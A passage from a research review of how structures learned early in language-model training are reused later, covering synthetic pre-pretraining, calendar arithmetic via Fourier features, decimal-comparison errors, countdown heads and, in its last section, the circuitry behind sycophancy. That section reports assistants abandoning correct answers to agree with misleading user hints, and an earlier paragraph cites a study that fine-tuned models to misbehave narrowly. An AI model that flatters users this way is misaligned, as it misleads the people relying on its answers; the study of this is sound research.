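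Stern and colleagues also found that, for a fixed amount of computing, models trained first on brackets or grids never predicted English better than models trained only on English, even when the English-only models had to repeat the same 100 million tokens. Adding the first stage without reducing the English training helped when there were 50 or 100 million tokens of English, but by a billion tokens the benefit had disappeared in models with the best starting weights. Wang and Russakovsky similarly found that pretraining mattered less in image networks as the new dataset grew.

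Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights and extended some runs of the 3-billion-weight model to 100 billion tokens. Training first on k-Shuffle Dyck raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points at 3 billion weights and by 0.6 at 7 billion. The gain at 3 billion did not shrink with longer training. These results are hard to compare with those of Stern and colleagues, who mainly measured prediction error. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used only one scheme for setting the starting weights and ran most settings only once, so a better baseline might have closed some of the gap.

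Yamaguchi and colleagues disagree with Hu and colleagues, concluding that bracket training helps the model retrieve things from earlier in a text and does not give it a preference for grammatical structure. BLiMP scores rose in nine of 12 combinations of model size and training text, but the gain exceeded its fluctuation during training in only one. Scores on a test in which the model has to predict the repetition of an earlier list of nouns improved in all 12. Their conclusion seems plausible, since matching a bracket requires finding its partner.

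### Forgetting the first task

Stern and colleagues measured prediction error on brackets, grids and computer code throughout training, and found that it began to rise as soon as the English stage started. If the benefit came from a reused ability, we might expect the model to remain good at the first task. When they took 5% of every batch from the first task's data, the models kept improving on that task, but their English did not improve significantly.

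Stern and colleagues take the rising error on brackets as a sign that English training gradually overwrites what the first stage taught. The counting experiments are a reason for caution, because those models had also stopped performing their old task but still contained the old count. The error measures behaviour, and a wrapper could raise it without removing what the model had learned about brackets. One could distinguish the two explanations by briefly retraining the model on brackets and comparing its progress with that of a model never trained on them.

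### Which layers carry the old task

Hu and colleagues ablated only attention heads. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, also tested the MLP layers. They trained two-layer transformers on a simple first task, copied some or all of the weights into a new network, randomly initialized any remaining weights, and trained the whole network on a new task.

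In one case, the first task was to repeat a string, and the new task was to look up one value among 30 labelled values. The network reached 18.8% accuracy with all the old weights and 99.0% with only the old attention weights. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the attention layers had learned something useful for looking up values, while the MLP layers had become too specialised for repeating strings.

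*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a first task called Set, in which the model removes repeated symbols from a string. The table shows average accuracy after training on four new tasks. The model in the last row combines the attention layers of a model trained on Set with the MLP layers of one trained on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule.

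| Weights carried over | Look-up | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| all, from Set | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| attention only, from Set | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| attention from Set, MLPs from the automaton | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

In reversed addition, the digits run from right to left, so the model can carry digits in the order it writes them. On this task, the Set model scored 32 points lower than a network with no first task. Its attention layers alone lowered accuracy by 22 points, although the same layers helped with the other three new tasks. Accuracy doesn't show whether the errors resemble the old task, but if the model tends to leave out repeated digits, it is still applying the rule it learned for Set.

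Set also harmed Yamaguchi and colleagues' much larger model, which has 3 billion weights, lowering its average benchmark score by 7.2 points. They suggest this is because Set requires the model to know only whether a symbol has appeared, not where. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that a little training on Set helped with both English and code. The difference may be due to the amount of training. A few million tokens were enough in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, whereas 500 steps at Yamaguchi and colleagues' usual batch size come to about a billion. Too much training on brackets also did harm, so a shorter Set stage in the larger model would be worth testing.

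The type of layer that carries the benefit varies. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers kept from the first stage helped most with pure code, and MLP layers helped most with English. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), attention layers kept most of the benefit, and some of the harm from an overlong first stage came from the MLP layers. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) reports effects in both types of layer when image transformers are first trained on strings of symbols.

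Some of the benefit may not come from learned structure. Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the old weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. This removed most of the benefit for looking up values and for addition, but some remained for language modelling and sorting. That fits Stern and colleagues' finding that better starting weights can replace a first stage of training.

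### Good predictions from the wrong solution

A network can also learn its first task well, but in a way that doesn't suit the next one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor. The formula that best described them did not resemble Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

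They found a more recognisable trace of the first task in models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. On new tasks, the models' answers tended to depend on which moves were legal next, rather than on the full state of the board. This makes sense because the first task rewarded only legal moves.

The orbit result depends on how many earlier positions the network receives, as well as on its first task. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), transformers that predicted orbits from long histories fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, but those given only two positions computed gravitational forces internally. The number of positions probably also affects what a network can reuse later.

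### From small models to large ones

The counting experiments used a few tasks, each with its own marker, so no string had two correct answers. This makes it easy for fine-tuning to add a small change that affects only one ability. Ordinary text has no such markers, and a single sentence may draw on many abilities. Changes in a large model may therefore be more spread out and harder to remove by deleting a few neurons. The story models are closer to the case of ordinary text, and they also regained the old ability quickly.

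The sharp boundary between stages is a bigger problem for the bracket experiments. A large language model trains on thousands of tasks, mixed together, throughout pretraining. This continued training on early tasks should protect the abilities it learned first from the forgetting that Stern and colleagues observed. But a given head's first task is often unclear, as with the copying heads in GPT-2. The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is much clearer in large models, so I expect the findings about wrappers to carry over better than those about brackets.

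*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used invented data to vary the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. It then gave all the models the same fine-tuning, which taught them to misbehave in one narrow area. As the share increased, misbehaviour in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. As in the counting experiment, earlier training had the most effect on a task that the model had not yet learned well.

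## Numbers: adding months, comparing decimals and counting characters

Researchers can now identify individual neurons that an ordinary language model uses for several everyday tasks with numbers. But nobody controlled the order in which the model learned those tasks, unlike in the experiments with small transformers.

### From August to fourteen to February

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with eight billion weights, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also asked about weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=".

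One way to answer the question about August is to move six steps round a circle of twelve months. This seemed a likely method, because language models do represent months and weekdays in circles: the activations for January to December lie roughly on a ring. The other way is to treat the question as an ordinary sum:

1. Convert August to 8.
2. Add 6 and 8 to get 14.
3. Convert 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama does the second. Their main tool was *distributed alignment search*, a form of activation patching that copies only a small part of an activation. A training procedure looks for a few directions, here at most 16, that carry one variable, such as the starting month. If the directions it finds do carry the starting month, copying the activation along them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

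They could swap the starting point and the number of steps separately at the end of the question, just before the MLP block of layer 18. The model then gave the expected answer in at least 93% of tests in all three calendar tasks. Just after that block, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could swap the answer as a whole. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in this block. The circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout the network, but probes found no reliable circle at the end of the question until layers 22 to 25, after the model had formed the sum.

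The strongest evidence comes from patching between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months at layer 18, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the expected month about as often as it answers such questions correctly without any patching. They also copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. More than 60% of these patches produced the expected number or that number plus 100, and none made the model answer with a month. (The extra hundred may appear because sums over months never reach 100, so the model has no need to represent the hundreds.)

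Sums of 3 and 15 both give March, but patching from the two kinds of question produced different numbers. A model that only moved around a circle of twelve months would not have kept the difference between 3 and 15.

The results for weekdays are less consistent. Their sums came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they can't explain how the model numbers the days. Part of the reason may be that weekdays, unlike months, have no standard numbering.

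### Adding on several clocks

Llama represents the sum with *Fourier features*, which give a number's position on several circles of different lengths, like the hands of several clocks. On a clock with period T, the number n stands at this angle:

angle = 360° × n / T

The activations encode the angle as two quantities, its sine and its cosine. A clock with period 10 shows the last digit of a number, one with period 5 shows the remainder after division by 5, and one with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. To add two numbers, one adds their angles. On the clock with period 10:

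6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°

216° + 288° = 504°, a full turn plus 144°, which is the position of 4

This is right, because 14 ends in 4. But 4 and 24 end in 4 too, so the model also needs clocks with longer periods to tell these numbers apart, and Feucht and colleagues found clocks with periods 20, 50 and 100. Llama doesn't add months on a clock with period 12. If it did, the same sum would give 180° + 240° = 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2, and the model would get February directly.

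A clock with period 100 could distinguish all the numbers up to 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers would be only 3.6° apart. On a clock with period 2, they are 180° apart. When Feucht and colleagues ablated just two neurons that tell odd sums from even ones, the model gave less probability to the right answer and more to the numbers next to it.

To test whether the calendar tasks use the same clocks as plain addition, the researchers trained probes to read the clocks in plain sums, then used the directions the probes found to steer the model on calendar questions. For example, "four months after March" is the sum 4 + 3 = 7, so setting the clocks to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering did shift the model's answers towards the chosen targets, but the added signal had to be ten times its normal strength, so later layers may also use other information.

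Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding. In the MLP block of layer 18, 28 neurons write strongly to the directions that carry the answer to a plain sum. By the same criterion, 26 neurons are involved for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these are among the 28 for addition. The 28 make up about 0.2% of the block, but ablating them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other neurons in the block instead left accuracy at 86%.

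Each of the 28 neurons belongs to one clock. It pushes that clock's hand in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the inputs, and the pushes from all the neurons on a clock add up to the right position. Each neuron in this model multiplies two quantities that it calculates from its input. In the calendar tasks, for about 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends on the starting point and the other on the number of steps. For example, one neuron on the clock with period 5 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on.

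This overlap is far more specific than two circuits sharing the same large components. The neurons respond in similar patterns in every task, and their outputs from one task are still meaningful when patched into another.

### Errors past the end of the year

The model's mistakes fit this account. On questions with at most one full cycle of steps, it answered 82% correctly for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Feucht and colleagues also asked questions with up to two full cycles of steps. The table groups all the questions by the size of the sum before the model converts it to a month, day or hour.

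| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

The model always answers "three months after June" correctly, but it is much less reliable when the answer falls in the next year, as in "three months after November". The two questions would be equally hard for a model that added months by moving around a circle. A model that adds in base ten gets 14 for the second question (11 + 3) and needs an extra step to convert that to February.

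When the model answered questions about months wrongly, 63% of the patches into a plain sum still revealed the correct total. For "twenty months after October", patching could reveal the number 30, although the model failed to convert it to June. So the shared neurons had often added correctly, and the mistake came afterwards, in a conversion that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that this can happen in language models generally, because many mechanisms contribute to each answer and the others may outweigh a sound one.

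The evidence that Llama uses the same neurons to add numbers and months is about as good as such evidence gets in a large model. But the study contains no evidence that Llama learned to add numbers first, so its errors past December may not be an inherited bias. They would be one if Llama had learned to add in base ten, reused this for the calendar, and then had trouble where the calendar doesn't follow base ten. As with GPT-2's copying heads, the neurons could instead have formed for all these tasks at once. A researcher could investigate this in a model whose developers published copies from many points in pretraining, by checking whether the shared neurons could add numbers before they could add months.

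The study also has no origin comparison, because every measurement comes from one finished model. The errors have other plausible causes. People rarely write about the month twenty months after October, so the model may have had little practice with such questions. It is also bad at remainders in general. When Feucht and colleagues asked directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24, with sums of the same size, it did worse than on the calendar questions. October is month 10, and the answer is June, month 6, because 30 divided by 12 leaves 6. A model that can't reliably work out that remainder will have trouble with the question, whatever it learned first.

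### Learning to add with and without pretraining

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared a pre-trained GPT-2 XL with one that started from random weights. Both were trained on the same sums, which added two numbers of up to 260. The pre-trained network reached 99.74% accuracy on new sums, compared with 94.44% for the other.

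The pretrained network used clocks with short periods to get the exact answer and clocks with long periods to get its approximate size. When Zhou and colleagues filtered out the long periods in the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 36%, and wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. When they filtered out the short periods in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and wrong answers were off by less than 6. The network trained from scratch had no distinct clocks with short periods, and its answers were often off by one.

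Zhou and colleagues traced the benefit of pretraining to the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model first uses to represent tokens. GPT-2 Small, a network of 124 million weights, reached only 53.95% when trained from scratch. When they instead gave it the pretrained model's embeddings, froze them, and started all its other weights at random, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds.

The embeddings existed before the addition task, the network had to use them, and including them changed the result. This is good evidence for an inherited benefit. However, the clocks in the embeddings may not be responsible for it, since Stern and colleagues found that the size of the embeddings alone can matter a great deal. A useful control would keep the pretrained embeddings but assign them to the wrong numbers, which would preserve their sizes and destroy the clocks.

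Pretraining may affect the type of error as well as the number of errors. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same sums to other pretrained models without fine-tuning them, the errors were mostly multiples of 10: 73% of them for Phi-2, 93% for GPT-J, and all of them for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models that use short-period features to get the last digit right but misjudge the size of the answer would make such errors. But a mistake in the tens column of an ordinary written sum also gives an error that is a multiple of 10, and these models differ from the network trained from scratch in much more than pretraining. The fine-tuned GPT-2 XL would be the fairest comparison, but at 99.74% accuracy it made only about 18 errors in the test.

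*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of every language model it examined. The same periods appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because writers favour round numbers, so a visible period does not prove that a network has learned anything useful. To test whether a network had, the researchers trained probes to read remainders from the embeddings. The periods were more prominent in an LSTM, an older type of network, than in a transformer, but the probes on the LSTM did no better than chance.

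Fu and colleagues next changed the pretraining text to find out what makes the clocks usable. They pretrained transformers with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text and scored the probes for remainders after division by 10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Pretraining text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 29 |
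| Every number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The usable clocks thus come partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. Llama may have formed its clocks while learning to predict prices, dates and quantities, and may have only later used them for addition.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models from the first and last rows on the same addition problems, and the model pretrained on the original text learned much faster. This origin comparison measures only learning speed. A test for inherited bias would have to compare the two models' mistakes once both had learned to add.

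Training on addition alone, without any text, can also produce the clocks. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. When the sums stayed below 1,000, the probes were near chance. The difference arises because these models split numbers into tokens of up to three digits. In a long sum, the model may have to add 678 and 500 in one group, write 178 and carry 1, which requires finding the remainder after division by 1,000. In a short sum, each number is one token, so the model never has to find a remainder. Zhou and colleagues also used one token per number, which probably explains why their networks needed pretraining to acquire short clocks.

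The base used in training also affects which clocks a model learns. Models trained on sums in base 15 learned usable clocks with periods 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because 16, unlike 10 (2 × 5) and 15 (3 × 5), isn't a product of smaller numbers with no common factor. By the same reasoning, training in base 12 should produce clocks with periods 3, 4 and 12.

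To test whether the calendar errors come from base-10 addition, a researcher could train one network on long sums in base 10 and another on long sums in base 12, then teach both to add months from the same examples. If only the base-10 network made errors when sums went past December, and ablating or patching its adding neurons accounted for the difference, the errors would be inherited from base 10.

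### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

In 2024, users noticed that several language models judged 9.8 to be smaller than 9.11, although 9.8 is the larger decimal. But version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8, verse 9:11 in a book of the Bible comes after 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. A model that has learned to order such pairs might apply the same order to decimals.

In 2024, the research organisation Transluce used Monitor, its interface for inspecting neurons, to examine the error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the assistant version of the model in the calendar experiments. When the model compared the two numbers, neurons with labels about Bible verses and the September 11 attacks were active. Removing the verse neurons raised the model's accuracy on such comparisons by 21 percentage points.

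The intervention is evidence that these neurons contribute to the error. But the error is an inherited bias only if the neurons first formed for Bible verses, and their label is the only evidence that they did.

A language model wrote the labels. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, fine-tuned it to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and by automated measures its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. But even a perfect description only covers the texts that activate a neuron in the finished model, and the neuron may have responded to something else earlier in training. A neuron labelled as responding to verse references may also respond to any two small numbers separated by a punctuation mark, and have that label only because verse references are the clearest examples in the texts the describing model was given.

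Labels also depend on who or what writes them. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists two explanations for one sparse autoencoder feature in the same Llama model. One language model described it as "religious texts", and another as responding to verse references and markers such as "1:16". Activity on a question about decimals would be odd for a feature that detects religious texts, but not for one that detects verse references, which have nearly the same format as decimals.

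In a comment on *Introducing Transluce, a Letter from the Founders*, a user describes asking Llama how many *r*s there are in "berry". The model answered zero. The user found active neurons with labels about currency and Indian cities, guessed that the model was reading "rs" as rupees, and suppressed those neurons. The model then correctly answered two. The guess may be right, but the fix is weak evidence for it, because this is one question about one word and suppressing other neurons might have worked as well.

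Later work on comparing numbers has found repairs that don't depend on labels. *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a post on a personal blog, ranks the neurons in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, by how much they push the answer towards "yes" or "no". Ablating the 50 most harmful neurons greatly reduced the errors on some types of comparison. According to the post, the model represents the correct comparison internally, and the last MLP block then pushes the answer towards "yes". The ablated model still tended to be misled by the number of decimal places. Both faults can be explained without reference to Bible verses.

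*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) also studies Llama-3.1-8B, whose error in comparing numbers depends on the format of the prompt. Formats that work and formats that fail shared only 10% of their sparse autoencoder features at layer 7 but 80% at layer 10, with some features 1.5 times as strong in the failing formats. Intervening on eight or more of the 16 even-numbered attention heads in layer 10 repaired the error completely, while intervening on seven or fewer had no effect. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a summary from the researchers' university, says that even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers. That would be surprising, since the numbering of heads is largely arbitrary, and it needs confirmation in other models.

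The dependence on format is more relevant to the question of history. The digits are the same in every format, so an association between 9.11 and Bible verses can't be the whole explanation. It could still contribute if some formats activate the verse neurons more than others. The intervention on the heads doesn't show whether it does, because a repair at layer 10 could compensate for a fault from an earlier layer.

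To test whether learning verse references contributes to errors with decimals, researchers could pretrain two small models on nearly the same text, leaving verse references out of one set and an equal amount of unrelated religious text out of the other. They would then give both models the same later training and compare how often each misjudges decimals. They would also have to account for version numbers and dates, which teach the same order. If removing the verse references made no difference, the neurons might still contribute to the error but have a misleading name.

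### Counting down to the end of a line

Models also reuse a method for tracking how much space is left on a line. In text with a fixed line width, such as an old e-mail, a writer starts a new line when the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. The prediction depends on the line width and the number of characters already on the line. The model represents each of these counts as a position on a curve in its activations, and attention heads compare the two positions.

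In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the same arrangement in a different model and task. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length that ended in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, almost all the sentences had exactly the right length. The errors grew slowly for longer targets, and the median error was still under four words at a target of 24 words.

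To find where the model stores the target length, Dunefsky and colleagues copied activations from a prompt with a shorter target into one with a longer target. Copying the activations at "-word" in "10-word" made the model much more likely to end its sentence early. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18, so later tokens must read the target from that position by layer 18. Three attention heads in that layer, which the researchers call *countdown heads*, do most of the reading. One is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one near the end, and their combined output rises smoothly until just before the target length.

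The same heads also work with targets that the prompt doesn't state. When a prompt contained two random character strings of equal length and the start of a third, the model tended to end the third at the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the third string at about the shorter length. It therefore stores the length of each string at its closing mark.

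The model stores these lengths similarly for random strings, DNA sequences and requests for sentences. Dunefsky and colleagues matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length in another kind with the most similar activation. The pairs lay close to a straight line, as if the model used one scale with a fixed conversion rate between characters and words. They also searched ordinary text and found that the countdown heads were active in tables made of typed characters and in tweets quoted in news articles.

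The similarity between Claude and Llama can't show whether the heads formed for wrapped lines before other tasks used them. Both models may have developed this method independently because it suits any task with a length limit, much as Fu and colleagues found similar number features in very different networks. The order of learning is easier to investigate within Llama. Pretraining text contains many tables and tweets, while requests for a sentence of exactly ten words are more typical of post-training. Meta has also released the base model, so a researcher could check whether it has the countdown heads and whether they already track the lengths of strings.

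The errors in long sentences may come from these heads, for example if neighbouring counts become harder to distinguish as they grow. If so, similar errors should appear in tables and strings after accounting for the fixed conversion rate. This would show that the tasks share a limitation, but not that the limitation came from the first task.

The line-breaking study contains a better candidate for an inherited bias. Gurnee and colleagues found that inserting certain strings, such as "@@", into a line of prose disrupts Claude's character count. Attention heads that normally attend to the last line break then attend partly to the inserted string, and the model misestimates how much of the line it has used. In files that list changes to computer code, "@@" marks the start of a changed passage, so restarting a count there may be sensible in those files, though it is a mistake in prose. Comparing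 two models that differ only in whether their pretraining included such files would show whether the mistake comes from code.

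## Assistants that follow misleading hints through heads formed in pretraining

Language-model assistants often give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Many researchers blame post-training, because it rewards answers that people like, and people like agreement. But pretraining may already have built the parts of the model that carry a user's suggestion to the answer. To test this, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced the attention heads involved from base models to finished assistants. For two model families, the developers had also released copies saved between the stages of post-training.

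### A question and a hint

The model first answers a multiple-choice question by itself, then answers it again with a hint toward a wrong option. There are four main types of hint, shown here for a question where B is wrong:

- *Suggested answer*: the user writes "I think the answer is B."
- *Prior commitment*: the conversation falsely shows that the model has already answered B.
- *Distractor fact*: the prompt includes an irrelevant fact about option B.
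- *Wrong example*: the same question appears earlier in the prompt with B as its answer.

None of these is real evidence for B. Gupta and colleagues use two measures of a hint's effect:

caving = questions on which the hint changes a correct answer to the hinted one / questions answered correctly without the hint

susceptibility = probability of the hinted option with the hint − its probability without the hint

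If a hint raises the probability of B from 10% to 35% while the correct option stays ahead at 50%, susceptibility is 25 percentage points, but the model has not caved. The assistants in the study caved to all four types of hint, at rates from 4% to 98%.

### Eight heads for four types of hint

To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues took each head's output on the question without the hint and patched it into the end of the hinted prompt. They ranked the heads by how many changed answers this reversed, then patched the top eight together. This reversed 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads. In Llama, they had also used a fifth of these answers to select the heads. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight reversed only 44%, so more heads contribute in that model.

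The researchers checked whether the eight heads were a mixture of specialists, two for each type of hint, by selecting heads using three types and testing them on the fourth. In Llama and Gemma-2-9B, these heads reversed between 60% and 98% of the answers that the fourth type had changed.

Gupta and colleagues call a head a *reader* if it attends mainly to the letter of the hinted option, and a *writer* if patching it has a large effect but it attends mainly to something else. Gemma-2-2b is the only model in which they tested whether readers pass the hint to writers. Patching three readers there reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only one when the writers kept their original outputs. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 answers, but only 3 when the writers kept their original outputs, so the writers also pass on the effects of other heads. A head may also attend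 to a letter because the model is about to choose it, but the patching results don't depend on the reader and writer labels.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated the heads that carry a user's opinion from those that retrieve an answer. They changed Llama's answer either by stating a wrong opinion or by swapping the letters of two options, which gave the correct answer a new letter. Some late heads mattered in both cases, but a group of earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. On questions where Llama had always agreed with the opinion, patching four of these *opinion heads* reduced agreement to 13.5%.

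### Base models already cave

Gupta and colleagues next tested whether post-training had built hint-following into the heads' own weights. For three readers and three writers, they replaced the assistant's weights with the base model's, both those that determine what a head attends to and those that determine what it writes. In an early version of Tulu-3, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, the caving rate hardly changed, going from 80% to between 81% and 82%, and in Gemma-2-2b it went from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

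Copying Tulu's first twelve layers into the base model raised caving from 21% to 90%, so copying weights can change behaviour in this setup. However, a head copied into the assistant still receives its input from the assistant's other layers, so the result of copying heads shows only that the difference between the models isn't in the copied weights.

Assistants read text in a chat format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Many base models rarely answer correctly in this format, so they have few correct answers that a misleading hint could change. This makes it hard to compare how often base models and assistants cave. Both kinds of model can read plain text. The table shows caving rates on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without the hint.

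| Model | Base, plain text | Assistant, plain text | Base, chat | Assistant, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, post-training appears to create caving in Llama and both Gemma models, but in plain text their base models cave at least as often as the assistants. Only OLMo-2 caves more after post-training in both formats, and its increase in plain text was not significant when the researchers scored generated answers instead of letter probabilities.

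A lower caving rate doesn't mean that an assistant gives the hint less weight. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one and how much of that lead the suggestion removes, which they call the push:

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The answer changes to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. A suggestion with a push of 3 will change the answer of a base model with a lead of 2 but not that of an assistant with a lead of 4, although it pushes both equally. Yao and colleagues found that post-training generally increased the lead. They also found that every base model they tested gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source.

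Chen, Ying and colleagues patched individual heads in a base Llama model, which Gupta and colleagues didn't do in their base models. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in the base model and the assistant. This is the most direct evidence that the heads existed before post-training. The assistant's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, 0.116 compared with 0.051 on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer. The effect of the late heads hardly changed.

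This doubling is compatible with the weight-copying result if post-training mainly changes the input to the opinion heads. But the assistant's prompts were in chat format and the base model's were in plain text, which may explain part of the difference.

### Two hundred examples without hints

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. Before this training, the base model gave the hinted answer on about a fifth of the test prompts in chat format. Afterward, it did so on 86% to 94%, compared with 80% for the version of Tulu trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of code raised the figure to between 81% and 91%.

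The same heads were largely responsible for the changed answers. Patching the eight heads previously found in Meta's Llama assistant reversed 54% to 73% of those answers after general training and 37% to 58% after training on code. Patching random heads reversed at most 4%.

The new examples contained no hints, so they can't have directly taught the model to follow hints. The position code in Lubana and colleagues' image networks similarly survived fine-tuning on pictures without the box. The new examples may still have encouraged hint-following indirectly, because they taught the model to do what a user asks.

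A simpler explanation is that the training taught the model to answer questions in chat format, after which it followed hints as it already did in plain text. Without a hint, the model answered 3% of the test questions correctly in this format before training and about half after training on the 200 examples. But an experiment without training suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary exchanges before each question, either as chat turns or as plain pairs of questions and answers. On 41 prompts that the base model answered correctly after both versions, adding a hint changed 19 answers after the chat turns and none after the plain pairs. The chat roles therefore seem to matter, but the 41 prompts used only 11 different questions, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

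### The last stage of training

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 post-trained their models in three stages. They first fine-tuned the models on example answers, then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the answers, for example to mathematical problems.

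Gupta and colleagues compared the models before and after the final stage. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The increases ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The exception was the 70-billion-weight Tulu model, the largest, but the final stage had changed its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion version.

To find the source of the increase, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints. They ran each one with the other's attention in six middle layers, just below the first reader, and left all its other computations unchanged. They then calculated how much of the difference in susceptibility had moved:

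share moved = (susceptibility after the swap − original susceptibility) / (other checkpoint's susceptibility − original susceptibility)

For example, if the two checkpoints had susceptibilities of 0.30 and 0.36, and the swap raised the first to 0.34, the swap would have covered 0.04 of the 0.06 difference, or 67%. For suggested answers, the actual shares were 72% and 73% in Tulu-3-8B and 61% and 62% in OLMo-2-7B, depending on the direction of the swap.

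The location is less certain than these figures suggest. Gupta and colleagues had required in advance that the middle layers move more than twice as much as any control set without middle or reader layers. Tulu failed this test because random sets that included layer 17, which contains its main writer, moved 63% to 74%. In a second round that excluded this layer, all 20 random sets in each model moved less than 30%. But the researchers had noticed layer 17's role while using the same questions, so the second round isn't fully independent.

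The study as a whole did not meet 13 rules set in advance, and the researchers' log of them has no external timestamps. The increase in susceptibility is better supported than the account of which layers cause it.

Post-training can also make a larger difference than this last stage. Meta's own assistant, built from the same base model as Tulu-3-8B, was 15 to 16 percentage points less susceptible on matched questions. The two models had identical pretraining, so the gap must come from post-training.

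### What human preferences can explain

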